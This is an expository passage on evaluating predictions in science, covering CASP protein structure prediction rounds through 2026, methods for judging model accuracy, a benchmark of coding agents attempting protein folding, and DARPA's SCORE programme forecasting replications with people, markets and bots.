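CASP15 also tested a popular claim about protein language models, which are trained on large numbers of separate sequences and predict a protein's structure without first aligning its sequence with those of related proteins. Their developers had argued that this would help with proteins that have few or no known relatives. Assessors found no such benefit on CASP15's targets, and the two entries that used language models were not yet competitive with those that used aligned sequences. Two entries are a small sample, but the test used targets that the claim's supporters had not chosen.

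In CASP16, held in 2024, assessors reported that predictors had not missed the fold of any target. The top groups were close together in the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *groups analysis*. Yang-Server came first with an average GDT_TS of 87.6 over 84 domains, Yang's laboratory took the first three places, and the fourth-placed group averaged 87.1. The winning average is lower than AlphaFold 2's median of 92.4 in 2020, but this doesn't show that accuracy fell, because the targets were different and a few bad cases lower an average more than a median. Yang-Server scored between 30 and 40 on one domain, so the assessors' finding must mean that at least one group got each fold right, not that the best program always does.

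The assessors called the progress since 2022 "very subtle". The remaining errors were in irregular stretches of chain, in fragments cut from longer proteins, and in proteins that change shape when they bind to a partner. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, add the effects of mutations to this list but see hardly any room left to improve backbone predictions. When the best entries lie within half a point of each other, their scores give little evidence of which method is best, and CASP has shifted its focus to problems where methods still fail.

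#### Complexes

Many proteins work only when several chains are bound together, and predicting such a complex means finding which surfaces touch. AlphaFold 2 was built for single chains, and DeepMind later released a version for complexes. In CASP15 the community's models beat that version on over a third of the targets, mostly because predictors had collected better sets of related sequences, generated many more candidate structures, or assembled large complexes by hand from smaller pieces. The best two groups succeeded on 30 of 41 complexes. Complexes of antibodies with the molecules they recognise stayed difficult. The immune system produces new antibodies within weeks, so the two surfaces have no long shared evolutionary history for a program to use.

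*Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found moderate improvement since 2022, probably thanks to AlphaFold 3 and to top groups generating very large numbers of models. But one group did much better than the rest on targets with antibodies, succeeding on over 60% of them without using AlphaFold 3 or the earlier AlphaFold for complexes as its main method. Researchers who had concluded from the 2020 result that only successors to AlphaFold were worth developing would have missed this.

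A predicted complex can also have the correct overall shape but the wrong contacts between its chains. Target H1265 had 27 chains, nine copies of one protein and 18 of another. Slides by the CASP16 assessors, on the website of the Protein Structure Prediction Center, show a winning model of it with this error. A biologist using that model to choose which part of the surface to block with a drug would have got the wrong answer.

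#### Giving the clue in stages

Until CASP16, CASP usually gave predictors of protein complexes the stoichiometry (the number of copies of each chain) along with the sequences. Programs such as AlphaFold 3 need it as an input. But the stoichiometry is itself a finding, and a biologist starting on a new complex often doesn't know it. A score that depends on having it therefore overstates what the program can do for that biologist.

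CASP16 released many complexes in stages, so that groups committed themselves without the clue before they received it.

| Stage | What the predictors received | What the stage tested |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 0 | The sequences | Whether a group can work out the number of copies as well as the structure |
| Phase 1 | The sequences and the number of copies | The structure alone |
| Phase 2 | About 8,000 ready-made models per target as well | Whether a group can pick out the best candidates |

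One way to handle Phase 0 is to guess several plausible numbers of copies, have AlphaFold 3 build a model for each, and keep the number whose model scores highest. For H1265 the correct numbers are nine and eighteen copies, which few people would include among their guesses without a hint from a related complex.

Comparing the first two stages is a good way to measure how much the clue helps, because the same groups attempt the same targets and the clue is the only planned difference. However, the groups also have more time in the second stage and may have improved their methods in the meantime. The assessors of the single-protein category learned little from the added stages. Too few groups took part, and the assessors wrote that the experiments had design flaws and suggested improvements. Organisers of any staged test should expect many groups to skip an optional extra stage, because it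 adds work at the busiest time of the season.

#### RNA and small molecules

CASP added RNA in 2022, with 12 targets. RNA is a chain like a protein, but it has four kinds of building block instead of about twenty, and biologists have solved far fewer RNA structures for a network to learn from. Two teams of assessors scored the entries separately, using different measures, and agreed on which groups came first and second. This agreement is good evidence that the ranking did not depend on one choice of measure. Neither group used deep learning, and the deep-learning entries did significantly worse.

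Two years later the gap had closed, though partly because all the methods struggled. According to CASP, deep-learning methods in 2024 were usually no better than classical ones, and both failed badly on molecules that resembled no known structure. *Hierarchical Breakdown of RNA Structure Prediction in CASP16*, by one of the groups that took part, also calls atomic precision a major challenge across the field. Predictions of how small drug-like molecules sit in a protein were also often less accurate than experiments, especially when predictors had few similar cases to draw on.

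### The money runs out

In July 2025 CASP was weeks from closing. Its grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had run out, and the organisers had heard nothing about their request the year before to renew the $800,000 award. Emergency support from the University of California, Davis, was due to end on 8 August, and the university had told the two people who run the programme that they would lose their jobs when it did. By the end of the month John Moult, CASP's co-founder, had told the news outlet STAT that DeepMind would make a one-time gift of an undisclosed amount, enough to keep CASP going for about 12 months.

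This is an obvious conflict of interest. DeepMind owes much of its scientific reputation to CASP, and many of today's entrants build on its programs, so it has a stake in how assessors compare AlphaFold with the alternatives. It also has other close ties to the organisers. John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, sits on CASP's scientific advisory board, and the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP16 Meeting Program* lists him as the first keynote speaker of 2024.

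A sponsor would find it hard to change a score, because CASP's assessors are independent and it publishes the models, so anyone can repeat the calculation. The decisions made before a round are easier to influence. Organisers choose the categories, the baseline program and the length of the windows, and a funder's preferences could affect these choices without anyone breaking a rule. The choices for 2026 don't look like a favour to DeepMind, since CASP announced that it would concentrate on areas where deep learning "has yet to deliver". DeepMind is also not the only developer of prediction programs on the advisory board, which includes David Baker. But the same board would look very different if one member's employer funded CASP every year.

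Accepting the gift seems to have been reasonable when the alternative was closure. It would have been better if the amount and conditions had been public, and better still if several companies had paid into a common fund. The gift also covered only the twelve months from July 2025, which ended before the 2026 round did. CASP's website still names an NIH institute as its sponsor, but that line may be left over from the old grant, so it is weak evidence that public money has returned.

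### CASP17

Predictions for the 2026 round began on 27 April and closed on 11 September, eleven days later than planned. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17 in numbers* (2026), a count taken partway through the season, lists 269 registered groups, including 74 automatic servers. By then the organisers had released 31 protein targets without giving the number of copies and 19 with it, along with 35 RNA targets, almost three times as many as in the whole 2022 round. Groups had submitted 25,945 models.

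CASP chose the categories in response to the failures of 2022 and 2024. Antibodies and other immune complexes have their own category for the first time. For the section on difficult proteins, CASP is seeking membrane proteins, viral proteins with few known relatives, and assemblies of more than 1,000 amino acids. It kept the two-stage release, in which every complex goes out first without its stoichiometry and then with it.

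CASP has also tightened some of its rules against leaks. Because experimenters can now solve some RNA structures very quickly, it shortened the prediction window for these targets. In the first week it released ten RNA targets to servers only, with a deadline of two days for most and four days for the larger ones released on the Friday.

The conference opened in Rome on 30 November, and CASP had promised to put the assessors' results online a day earlier. That evening 毛 and 杨 (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, announced several first places for a joint team led by Zheng Wei of Nankai University and Meng Xiangfei of the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin. Their system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among the candidates. According to the report, it came first for single proteins, for predicting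 the number of copies, for immune complexes and for complexes overall, and took three more first places for judging the accuracy of models. For complexes of proteins with RNA or DNA, the report claims first place only among the servers.

Xinhua's source is the supercomputer centre, which was part of the winning team. *超算与人工智能融合赋能生命科学* (胡, 2026), published in the *Tianjin Daily* the next morning, makes much the same claim, citing the city's science bureau. Neither report gives a score or quotes an assessor, so for now these are the team's own claims, not confirmed CASP17 results.

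The claimed first places are plausible. A group named Zheng came first for complexes in the 2022 joint assessment, and Zheng-Server came fourth for single proteins in 2024. CASP's 2026 server list has six names beginning with "Zheng". If all six belong to this team, it had several chances at each first place, and readers should check whether one entry won every category or different entries won different ones. The official tables should also show the size of each lead. In 2024, half a point separated first place from fourth for single proteins, and a win by that margin in 2026 would be weak evidence that the winner's method is better.

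## Judging candidate structures before the true one is known, 2006 to 2026

CASP has a separate category, accuracy estimation, for judging structures. The organisers give entrants models that other groups have built for a target, and the entrants estimate how accurate each one is, or pick the best, while the experimental structure is still secret. This separates judging from producing an answer, as the ranking phase of the seventh crystal structure test did.

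Since CASP's second round, predictors had been able to estimate the reliability of each residue in their own models. In 2006 CASP also began asking them to judge other groups' models. According to *New tools and expanded data analysis capabilities*, the organisers published the servers' models on CASP's website after the servers' deadline. Judges then had until the human groups' deadline to give each model a score between 0 and 1 and to estimate the error at each residue in ångströms. Moult and colleagues thought nobody would take structure modelling seriously unless modellers could reliably tell users how accurate a model was. Biologists who use a model normally have no experimental structure to check it against.

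### Selection loss

The simplest way to score a judge is by selection loss, the difference in score between the best model available and the one the judge chose. If the best model has a GDT_TS of 88 and the judge picks one that scores 81, the loss is 7. Nobody can calculate the loss until the experimental structure is known.

A judge can have a loss of zero and still choose a poor model, because the best candidate in the set may score only 30. The loss also depends on how much the candidates differ. When they are nearly identical, even a judge who picks at random has a loss near zero, so losses from different rounds are not directly comparable.

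Organisers could instead measure how high the judge ranked the best model, but near-copies distort this measure. Randall and Baldi (2008), in *SELECTpro*, imagine a judge who ranks the best model tenth, behind nine nearly identical models that score about 2 points lower. A second judge ranks it fifth, behind four varied models that score 10 to 20 points lower. The second judge does better on this measure but makes much larger mistakes. Randall and Baldi therefore also measure the "blunder", the gap in score between the best model and the worst one that the judge ranked above it.

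### How judges estimate accuracy

#### Trusting the majority

A consensus method compares every model with all the others and gives the highest score to the one most similar to the rest. It assumes that a shape many predictors arrive at is more likely to be correct than one that few do. This is reasonable if the predictors make independent mistakes, because there are many ways to be wrong and their errors will seldom coincide. Consensus methods rarely choose a very poor model, but they miss the best model when it is unlike the others.

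They fail badly when most of the candidates share an error. Suppose a judge has ten models of a protein. Three are good and score 85 against the true structure. The other seven put one half of the protein in the wrong place and score 50. Any two good models are 85% similar, and so are any two bad ones, but a good and a bad model are only 50% similar. The average similarity of each model to the other nine is then:

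- for a good model, (2 × 85 + 7 × 50) / 9 = 57.8
- for a bad model, (6 × 85 + 3 × 50) / 9 = 73.3

The judge picks a bad model and loses 35 points. If seven models had been good and three bad, the same method would have picked a good one. The method doesn't use the true structure, so adding candidates doesn't help if they come from programs with the same weakness. Shared weaknesses matter more now that most leading groups build on AlphaFold.

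#### Scoring one model at a time

A single-model method needs only the structure it is judging, so biologists can use it when they have just one model, whereas consensus methods need many. Randall and Baldi's program, SELECTpro, adds up physical energies, statistical patterns, and terms for how well the model matches features that other programs predict from the sequence, such as which residues are exposed to water. Such methods are sensitive to small local faults. Two overlapping atoms or a break in the chain can ruin the score of a model whose overall shape is right.

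Some methods combine the two approaches by building their own reference models and measuring how closely each candidate resembles them. CASP's assessors call these quasi-single-model methods. They don't depend on the other candidates, but a mistake in the reference models will affect every score.

#### The builder's own confidence

AlphaFold gives a confidence score, pLDDT, for each part of a structure it predicts. pLDDT estimates how well that part will score on the local distance difference test (LDDT), which checks whether nearby atoms in the predicted structure are the right distance apart. CASP used to ask predictors for the expected error in ångströms, but that error depends on how the assessors overlay the predicted structure on the real one. LDDT needs no overlay, and CASP adopted pLDDT as its standard in 2022.

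pLDDT predicts a specific number, so assessors can check its calibration much as they would check that of a probability. In 2024 they scored it by the gap between the predicted and actual values, because users rely on the number itself as well as on how it ranks the parts of a model.

### Results from 2006 to 2020

In 2006 a judge might face several hundred candidates for one target. The table shows results for five judging methods, compiled by Randall and Baldi from CASP's published data. The losses are averages per domain. The correlation is between a judge's scores and the true GDT_TS of all the models for a target.

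| Method | Approach | Average loss | Picked the best model | Within 10% of the best | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELECTpro | Single model | 5.07 | 12 of 95 | 66 of 95 | 0.68 |
| Circle-QA | Single model | 5.44 | 7 of 95 | 63 of 95 | 0.77 |
| LEE | Similarity to its own prediction | 6.83 | 10 of 93 | 51 of 93 | 0.81 |
| Pcons | Consensus | 7.75 | 7 of 95 | 53 of 95 | 0.81 |
| ProQ | Single model | 10.12 | 6 of 95 | 52 of 95 | 0.72 |

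Even SELECTpro picked the best model for only about one target in eight, although its choice was usually close to the best. Its developers made this comparison themselves, but using CASP's data, and they acknowledge that its lead over Circle-QA could be due to chance.

Pcons had one of the highest correlations but a larger loss than SELECTpro, which had the lowest correlation of the five. A judge can get a high correlation by separating terrible models from decent ones, but that doesn't help it choose among the best few. An organiser who wants to know whether a judge can pick the right answer should therefore measure the loss directly.

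A group also acts as a judge when it labels one of its own five models "model 1". A random choice would be its best model about one time in five. Servers in 2006 seem to have been poor at ranking their own models. In *Evaluation of 3D-Jury on CASP7 models*, Kaján and Rychlewski (2007) tested their own consensus method and found that it improved on the competing servers' choice of best model in most cases. Its score also separated good models from bad better than the servers' own reliability scores in 27 cases, and worse in five. These results don't establish how often a server ranked its best model first.

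By 2012 the organisers were releasing models in two sets, one of 20 models of very mixed quality and one of 150 of similar quality. The small set gave single-model methods a fairer test, because a consensus method has few models to compare in a set of 20. According to *On the Importance of the Distance Measures*, 37 groups took part and consensus methods usually did better, but judges found the 150 similar models harder to rank and no method could consistently pick the best model.

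Single-model methods then improved as developers trained them on more data with machine learning. *Protein quality assessment with a loss function designed for high-quality decoys* reports that they first matched or beat consensus methods in 2018. *An overview of comparative modelling and resources dedicated to large-scale modelling* reports that some single-model methods were already better than consensus methods at picking good models in the 2016 round. The dates may differ because the first paper's claim concerns overall performance and the second's concerns only selection.

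Combining methods also worked. In 2018 the MULTICOM team used a neural network, DeepRank, to merge many separate judgements. *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction* reports that DeepRank's average loss over 74 targets was 5.2 points, lower than that of any of the 23 other methods the team compared. In the next round, three of the team's judging programs had average losses of 7.3, 7.9 and 8.1, according to *Protein model accuracy estimation empowered by deep learning and inter-residue distance prediction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021). These figures look no better than SELECTpro's in 2006, but the targets and candidate models were different, so we can't tell from them whether judges improved.

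### Picking five models out of 8,040

By 2022 judging models of single proteins had become less pressing, and the category concentrated on complexes. *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16* (Fadini, Studer and Read, 2025) describes the 2024 round, in which entrants judged 13,640 models of 41 complexes. The assessors included a baseline that scored each model by its average similarity to all the others. Only a few entrants beat it, and all of those used consensus information to some degree.

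Judges improved at estimating accuracy at the places where chains touch. The average correlation between their estimates and one measure of these contacts rose from 0.41 for the top three groups in 2022 to 0.76 for comparable groups in 2024. For LDDT, calculated the same way in both rounds, the correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.67. The targets differed between rounds, so some of the gain may have come from easier cases.

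The 2024 round added a task in which judges had to pick the five best models of each target. A team in France produced 8,040 models per target, or fewer for the largest targets, using MassiveFold, which runs AlphaFold 2 thousands of times on the same target. For each measure of quality, the assessors added up the gaps between the five best models and the five the judge chose, which gives a selection loss over five picks. They weighted the measures so that a property measured in several ways did not count several times, then rescaled the result for each target so that the best judge got 0 and the worst got 1.

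This scale measures a group only relative to its rivals, so the assessors also looked up the true rank of the best pick that any group made for each target. That rank averaged 147th for overall shape (TM-score), roughly the top 2% of the pool, and 62nd for the contacts between chains (DockQ), roughly the top 1%. A typical group would have done worse, because these averages use only the best pick for each target.

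The average rank also makes the judges look worse than they were. For target T1292, many models had almost the same TM-score, so a low-ranked pick scored only slightly below the best. For another target, no model scored above 0.3 on DockQ, so there was no good model to pick. On each measure, at least one group picked the best model for ten targets.

Most groups beat AlphaFold 2's own confidence scores on single proteins and on complexes made of copies of one protein, but AlphaFold 2's scores did better than the groups on complexes of different proteins. The groups could compare thousands of models, but all the models came from the same network, so many probably shared its mistakes.

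SHORTLE, the most consistent group across all three kinds of target, used no deep learning. It compared statistical features of each model with those of 6,000 high-resolution experimental structures. The experimental structures were all single chains, but the method still worked well on complexes. The assessors found that the top ten groups performed very similarly, so SHORTLE's exact rank means little. Its success still shows that a judge can compete without depending on the program that built the models.

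### When the builder is the best judge

The 2024 assessors also used 93 protein domains to test how well 54 groups estimated the accuracy of their own models. All the best results came from the 25 groups that mostly gave a separate pLDDT confidence score for each atom rather than each residue. The top groups told the assessors that they had all used AlphaFold 3, which produces per-atom scores. The ranking therefore mostly reflected which groups had used AlphaFold 3, and Fadini and colleagues found little evidence that groups had changed its confidence scores.

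One group, PLMfold, appeared to improve on AlphaFold 3's estimates. Its members could not point to anything in their method that would explain the improvement, and it disappeared when the assessors removed the three most favourable of the 93 targets. The assessors concluded that it could largely be chance, and recommended that future rounds score only groups that do more than pass on another program's estimates.

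AlphaFold 3's confidence scores also compared well with estimates from outside judges. For 130 of its models of 26 complexes, the average pLDDT of each residue at the contact surfaces was among the best estimates of local accuracy. It was weaker on measures specific to contacts between chains, which pLDDT was not designed to predict. The comparison is uneven, because AlphaFold 3's scores use information from the process that built the model, while many outside judges can compare the model with those from other groups.

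Better confidence estimates also help experimenters. When crystallographers use a predicted structure to interpret their data, they can give less weight to the parts that are probably wrong. Fadini and colleagues calculated how much of an ideal model's signal AlphaFold 3's models would provide. The average score was 13.0 without confidence weights, 16.3 with one weight per residue and 17.6 with one per atom.

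A confidence score that is accurate on average can still rank the wrong model first. *Estimating protein complex model accuracy using graph transformers and pairwise similarity graphs* (2025) reports that AlphaFold does not always give its better models higher scores. For the 2026 round, CASP stopped asking entrants to judge other groups' models of single proteins, because the builders' own estimates had proved consistently reliable. It kept outside judging for the surfaces between chains in complexes, and added self-assessment for RNA, DNA and the binding of small molecules. Xinhua reported that the Nankai and Tianjin team took first places in the model-judging category, but did not give its selection losses.

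### Coding agents and their own attempts

*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, December 2026) tested whether general-purpose AI agents that write and run code could predict protein structures without AlphaFold. Twelve agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had a fixed time budget for targets from the 2024 CASP round. They had to predict the position of every atom and could not use other neural networks. They could search databases of sequences and structures in the open-book version but not in the closed-book version.

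The best agent, Fable 5.2, had a mean GDT_TS of 56.9 with the databases and 24.1 without them. The first score indicates a broadly correct fold, and the second is barely better than random. With the databases, agents came close to AlphaFold 3 on targets that had a close template. On targets where a template search found nothing, their mean score was less than half of AlphaFold 3's. Much of the agents' score with the databases therefore probably came from finding and adapting known structures.

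The test was not blind, because the 2024 round was long over and the agents might have seen some of its structures in training. The low closed-book scores suggest that the agents remembered little of use. The open-book databases could also have contained the answers, but the template search found no match for some targets, so at least those structures were probably missing.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether an agent could use standard energy calculations, from Rosetta and from a traditional force field, to choose the better of two attempts from the same session. The energy scores barely beat random guessing, which is right half the time. This finding concerns the scores and not the agents' own judgement, although an automatically generated summary on the paper's Hugging Face page describes it as a weakness in the agents' ability to choose.

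Two attempts by the same agent may be close in quality, which makes it harder to choose the better one but reduces the harm from a wrong choice. The average selection loss would measure how much quality is lost through wrong choices. Physics-based scores have always been vulnerable to small local faults, and an agent building a structure with its own code may well leave many of them. Because other neural networks were banned, the agents also could not use a trained confidence score such as pLDDT to choose between their attempts.

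## People and machines forecasting replications at scale, 2019 to 2026

The first replication markets each covered a few dozen claims, and the organisers had to replicate nearly all of them to pay the traders. Journals publish far more findings than anyone will replicate. In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began a programme to test whether people or machines could forecast replications on a much larger scale. According to The New York Times (2026), Adam Russell, the DARPA manager who proposed it, imagined a kind of credit score for science that would help officials tell which findings were solid enough to base a policy on.

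The programme was called Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE). The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 865 researchers took part. The centre chose the claims and organised the replications, two teams collected forecasts from people, and three teams built forecasting programs.

### Forecasting thousands of claims and testing a hidden few

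The centre drew a random sample of 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, in fields from criminology to marketing. People then forecast whether about 3,000 claims, one per paper, would replicate. The plan was to test only about 200 of these, half with new data and half with existing data that the original researchers had not used. Gordon, a member of one of the forecasting teams, explains in his doctoral thesis, *Estimating credibility of science claims* (2021), that his team did not know which claims the centre would choose.

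Forecasting many claims and testing only a few saves money, because a forecast costs little and a replication may take months. It also makes leaks less useful. A cheat would have to find out which claims were being tested and then get the results, and someone who runs one replication knows the answer to only one claim in 3,000. Forecasters also cannot save their effort for the claims being tested. Most of the results did not exist when Gordon's team finished collecting forecasts in September 2020. The pandemic had delayed the replications, which Gordon expected to be finished in 2022.

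Accuracy on the tested claims is a fair guide to accuracy on the rest only if the two groups are alike, and in SCORE they differed somewhat. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, report that 1,500 papers were eligible for replication, but the centre had to find researchers with the skills, money and interest to repeat them. Teams started on 198 papers and finished 164. Psychology supplied 24% of the sampled papers and 35% of the finished ones, probably because many psychology experiments are cheap to repeat. Forecasters could also guess which claims were likely to be tested, and Gordon's team asked its participants to estimate that likelihood for each claim.

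### Two ways to ask people

#### Replication Markets: a survey, then trading

Gordon's team, Replication Markets, ran ten monthly rounds of about 300 claims each. In the first week of each round, participants answered surveys in batches of ten claims without seeing one another's answers. They then traded for two weeks with an automatic market maker like those used in the earlier markets.

The team could not score the surveys against real results for years, so it used surrogate scoring, which estimates a participant's accuracy from other participants' answers. The best four participants in each batch won between $20 and $80. The team paid these prizes only after the round's market closed, so that nobody could trade on knowing how well they had done.

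In the market, a "yes" share was worth one point if the centre tested the claim and it replicated, and a "no" share was worth one point if the claim was tested and failed to replicate. Both were worth nothing if the centre never tested the claim. Each trader received 300 points a round, plus a bonus of up to 30% for regular participation, and lost any points they did not invest.

Suppose a claim has a 1 in 30 chance of being tested, the "yes" price is 0.60, and a trader thinks the claim has a 0.70 chance of replicating. Each point spent on "yes" returns (1/30) × 0.70 / 0.60 = 0.039 points on average, and each point spent on "no" returns (1/30) × 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.025. Unspent points are worthless, so the trader should buy "yes" even though both returns are small. The chance of testing doesn't affect this choice because it is the same for both sides.

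A claim that looks twice as likely to be tested offers traders twice the expected return, so they had a reason to favour claims that looked easy to replicate. Holzmeister and colleagues removed that incentive in their decision market by dividing payouts by each claim's chance of selection. SCORE's organisers could hardly have done the same, because selection depended on which researchers came forward.

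The team also set starting prices from the original p-values: 0.80 for values up to 0.001, 0.40 for values between 0.001 and 0.01, and 0.30 for anything higher. This was sensible because p-values had predicted the earlier replications well, but it means part of the market's accuracy came from the p-values rather than the traders. With so many claims open at once, some prices may hardly have moved. A trader who spread 300 points evenly over 300 claims would have shifted each price by less than half a percentage point. Scoring the starting prices alongside the final ones would show how much the trading added.

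#### repliCATS: a structured discussion

The other team, repliCATS, led by Fiona Fidler at the University of Melbourne, put people into small groups and used a procedure called IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate".

1. Each participant reads the paper and the claim, then privately gives a lowest, a highest and a best estimate of the probability that it will replicate, with reasons.
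2. The group sees everyone's estimates and reasons and discusses them.
3. Each participant privately gives a second set of estimates.
4. The team combines the second estimates into one forecast with a formula.

Participants in repliCATS can read a colleague's reasons, such as a concern that the sample is too small, and check them, while a market trader sees only a price and has to guess why it is high. Discussion can also spread one confident person's mistake through the whole group, but the private first estimate at least lets each person form a view before hearing the others.

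### How accurate the people were

In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, Mody and colleagues (2026) scored the repliCATS and Replication Markets teams on 37 replications. The Center for Open Science reports that the forecasters were right 76% of the time with repliCATS and 78% with Replication Markets, "by best performing metric". The paper's abstract gives these figures the other way round, as the top of each team's range, so one of the two documents has probably swapped them. This hardly matters, because the difference is only one claim out of 37.

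More importantly, both figures are the best of several results, and the typical results were lower. Each team produced more than one forecast per claim by combining the same people's answers in different ways. Replication Markets planned to submit ten sets of scores, and *repliCATS-SCORE*, which describes the other team's data, lists 38 methods of combining answers.

| Measure | Replication Markets | repliCATS |
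|---|---|---|
| Right, best version | 76% (28 of 37) | 78% (29 of 37) |
| Right, median version | 73% (27 of 37) | 68% (25 of 37) |
| Right, worst version | 68% (25 of 37) | 59% (22 of 37) |
| AUC, median version | 0.76 | 0.76 |

(The counts are the whole numbers that fit the published percentages.)

Someone who had to choose a formula before seeing the results could expect something like the median score. Picking the best of many versions afterwards rewards luck as well as skill, especially in a test on only 37 claims. If a method is right 70% of the time in the long run, its score on 37 claims will often fall anywhere between 55% and 85%.

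AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen claim that replicated had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen claim that failed. Guessing gives 0.5. The two teams had the same median AUC, so they ranked claims about equally well. The gap in the percentages came from where their forecasts fell relative to 50%.

The New York Times reports that the experts had a success rate of about three-quarters on 132 replications, while the abstract covers 37. The newspaper may be describing a later or larger analysis. If so, its figure is better evidence than the abstract's, because the margin of error would be about half as wide.

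#### The COVID-19 preprints

SCORE added 100 claims from social science preprints about the pandemic, which had not been peer reviewed. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) compares 98 repliCATS participants experienced in evaluating research with 88 beginners on these claims. The beginners were younger, had published less and did worse on a statistics quiz. The centre's replicators completed 29 replications large enough to count, and 19 succeeded.

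Beginners classified 69% of these claims correctly and experienced participants 61%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Predicting that every claim would replicate would have been right 66% of the time. The experienced participants expected 65% of the claims to replicate, almost exactly the true share, but their forecasts were only weakly correlated with which claims did (0.25, against 0.18 for the beginners).

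The study's other measure of accuracy, one minus the average absolute error, was 0.57 for the experienced group and 0.58 for the beginners. The paper describes such results as better than chance, which is 0.5. But forecasting 65% for every claim would have scored 0.55, and forecasting 100% for every claim would have scored 0.66. Absolute error rewards exaggerated forecasts, as it did in the comparison of markets with surveys, so it is a poor test of whether these people could tell good claims from bad ones.

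It is still unclear who counts as an expert at this task. The COVID-19 paper describes an earlier experiment in which 233 first-year students and members of the public judged whether 27 psychology and social science findings would replicate. They were right 59% of the time when they saw only a short description, and 67% when they also saw a measure of the strength of the evidence. Cancer researchers forecasting five mouse experiments, none of which replicated, were right only 30% of the time.

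### What the replications found

Tyner and colleagues published the replications in April 2026. Teams had tested 274 claims from 164 papers, and independent reviewers had checked each design in advance, usually with an original author if one agreed to help.

Of the 274 claims, 151 (55%) replicated by the usual standard, a significant effect with the same pattern as the original. Some papers supplied several claims, so the researchers also counted each paper once, giving it a fraction if only some of its claims replicated. On that count, 80.8 of the 164 papers (49%) replicated. The median effect was also much smaller in the replications, a correlation of 0.10 compared with 0.25 in the originals.

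Before the claim-by-claim rounds began, Replication Markets had also asked its participants to forecast the replication rate of each field and period. Gordon reports that they expected rates to differ between fields and to rise over time, and that they expected better results from their own field than from others. Observed rates ranged from 43% in economics to 63% in education, but neither the differences between fields nor those between years were statistically significant. The sample included just 13 education papers, so only very large differences would have been detectable.

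#### Thirteen definitions of success

Tyner and colleagues then scored the same replications by thirteen definitions of success. The share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on the definition.

| A replication succeeds if | Papers that replicated |
|---|---|
| The original and new data, pooled, show a significant effect | 75% |
| It does not rule out an effect that the original study had a one in three chance of detecting | 69% |
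| Its effect is within the range expected, given the uncertainty in both studies | 51% |
| It finds a significant effect with the same pattern | 49% |
| It provides strong evidence of an effect on a Bayesian test | 35% |
| Its margin of error includes the original effect size | 29% |

The top definition is generous because it counts the original result again, and every original result in the sample was positive. The bottom one is strict in an odd way, because a replication fails if it finds a much larger effect than the original did. The definitions therefore answer different questions, and the width of the range doesn't mean that replication is a matter of taste. But they also disagree about individual papers. The typical correlation between two definitions was 0.51. (Each definition could be applied to only some of the papers, from 108 to all 164, which accounts for a little of the variation.)

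How a project defines a successful replication can affect forecast scores more than who makes the forecasts. An average forecast of 49% is right under the usual definition. Under the pooled definition it is about 26 points too low, which alone adds 0.065 to the Brier score, and under the strictest definition it is about 21 points too high, which adds 0.043. In the earlier projects, the scores of markets and surveys differed by only 0.01 or 0.02. Organisers should settle on a definition and tell the forecasters before they begin, as Replication Markets did.

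Even with a fixed definition of success, a replication can give the wrong answer. The typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, but only about a 64% chance if the true effect was half as large, so low power may still have caused some failures, as in the earlier projects.

Replicators also have to decide what counts as the same study. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 experiment on American politics that used Barack Obama as its stimulus. A team repeating it years later could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. Researchers can also reach different conclusions from the same data. In another part of SCORE, at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers, and 74% of the analyses led to the original conclusion.

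### The three machine systems

DARPA's larger aim was automatic scoring, since even inexpensive human forecasts take time. Three teams built systems to do this. Pennsylvania State University built Synthetic Markets, a prediction market filled with trading bots, the University of Southern California built MACROSCORE, and the company TwoSix Technologies built A+. Between them, the systems used statistics and other features of the papers, networks of linked facts, and programs that broke down a paper's argument.

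None of the three systems consistently predicted which claims would replicate. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, report that the systems' scores matched the general spread of human judgements modestly well but did not separate claims that replicated from claims that failed.

One possible reason is that the teams designed the systems to predict what human experts would say, because replication results were scarce. The experts were wrong on roughly three claims in ten, so a system that imitated them imperfectly could lose most of what they knew. The Center for Open Science thinks the result is a reason for some caution about earlier studies in which machines predicted replications well. Brian Nosek, who directs the centre, told The New York Times that the programs were "picking up some kind of signal" but were not accurate enough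 to use alone.

### Markets that mixed people and bots

The Pennsylvania State group also put people and bots in the same market. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes six one-day events held in April 2023, each covering five SCORE claims from one field. SCORE had not yet published the outcomes, so the 97 researchers who traded could not look them up.

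Each bot corresponds to one of 402 studies whose replication result the developers already knew. A bot whose study replicated buys only "yes" shares, and a bot whose study failed to replicate buys only "no" shares. A bot buys when the new paper resembles its own study on 41 features, such as the strength of the statistics, the authors' records and the journal. During training, the program made copies of profitable bots with small random changes and dropped the others.

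Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that, by average absolute error, the hybrid markets matched or beat the bots in most fields (0.45 against 0.47 across all six). Brier scores calculated from their published prices provide another check. The people-only market covered only 15 claims in three fields, so the table compares it with the others on those claims.

| Forecast | Right, all 30 claims | Brier score | Right, 15 claims | Brier score |
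|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots alone | 17 | 0.249 | 8 | 0.262 |
| People and bots | 16 | 0.246 | 7 | 0.258 |
| People alone | – | – | 9 | 0.244 |
| Base rate every time | 17 | 0.246 | 8 | 0.249 |

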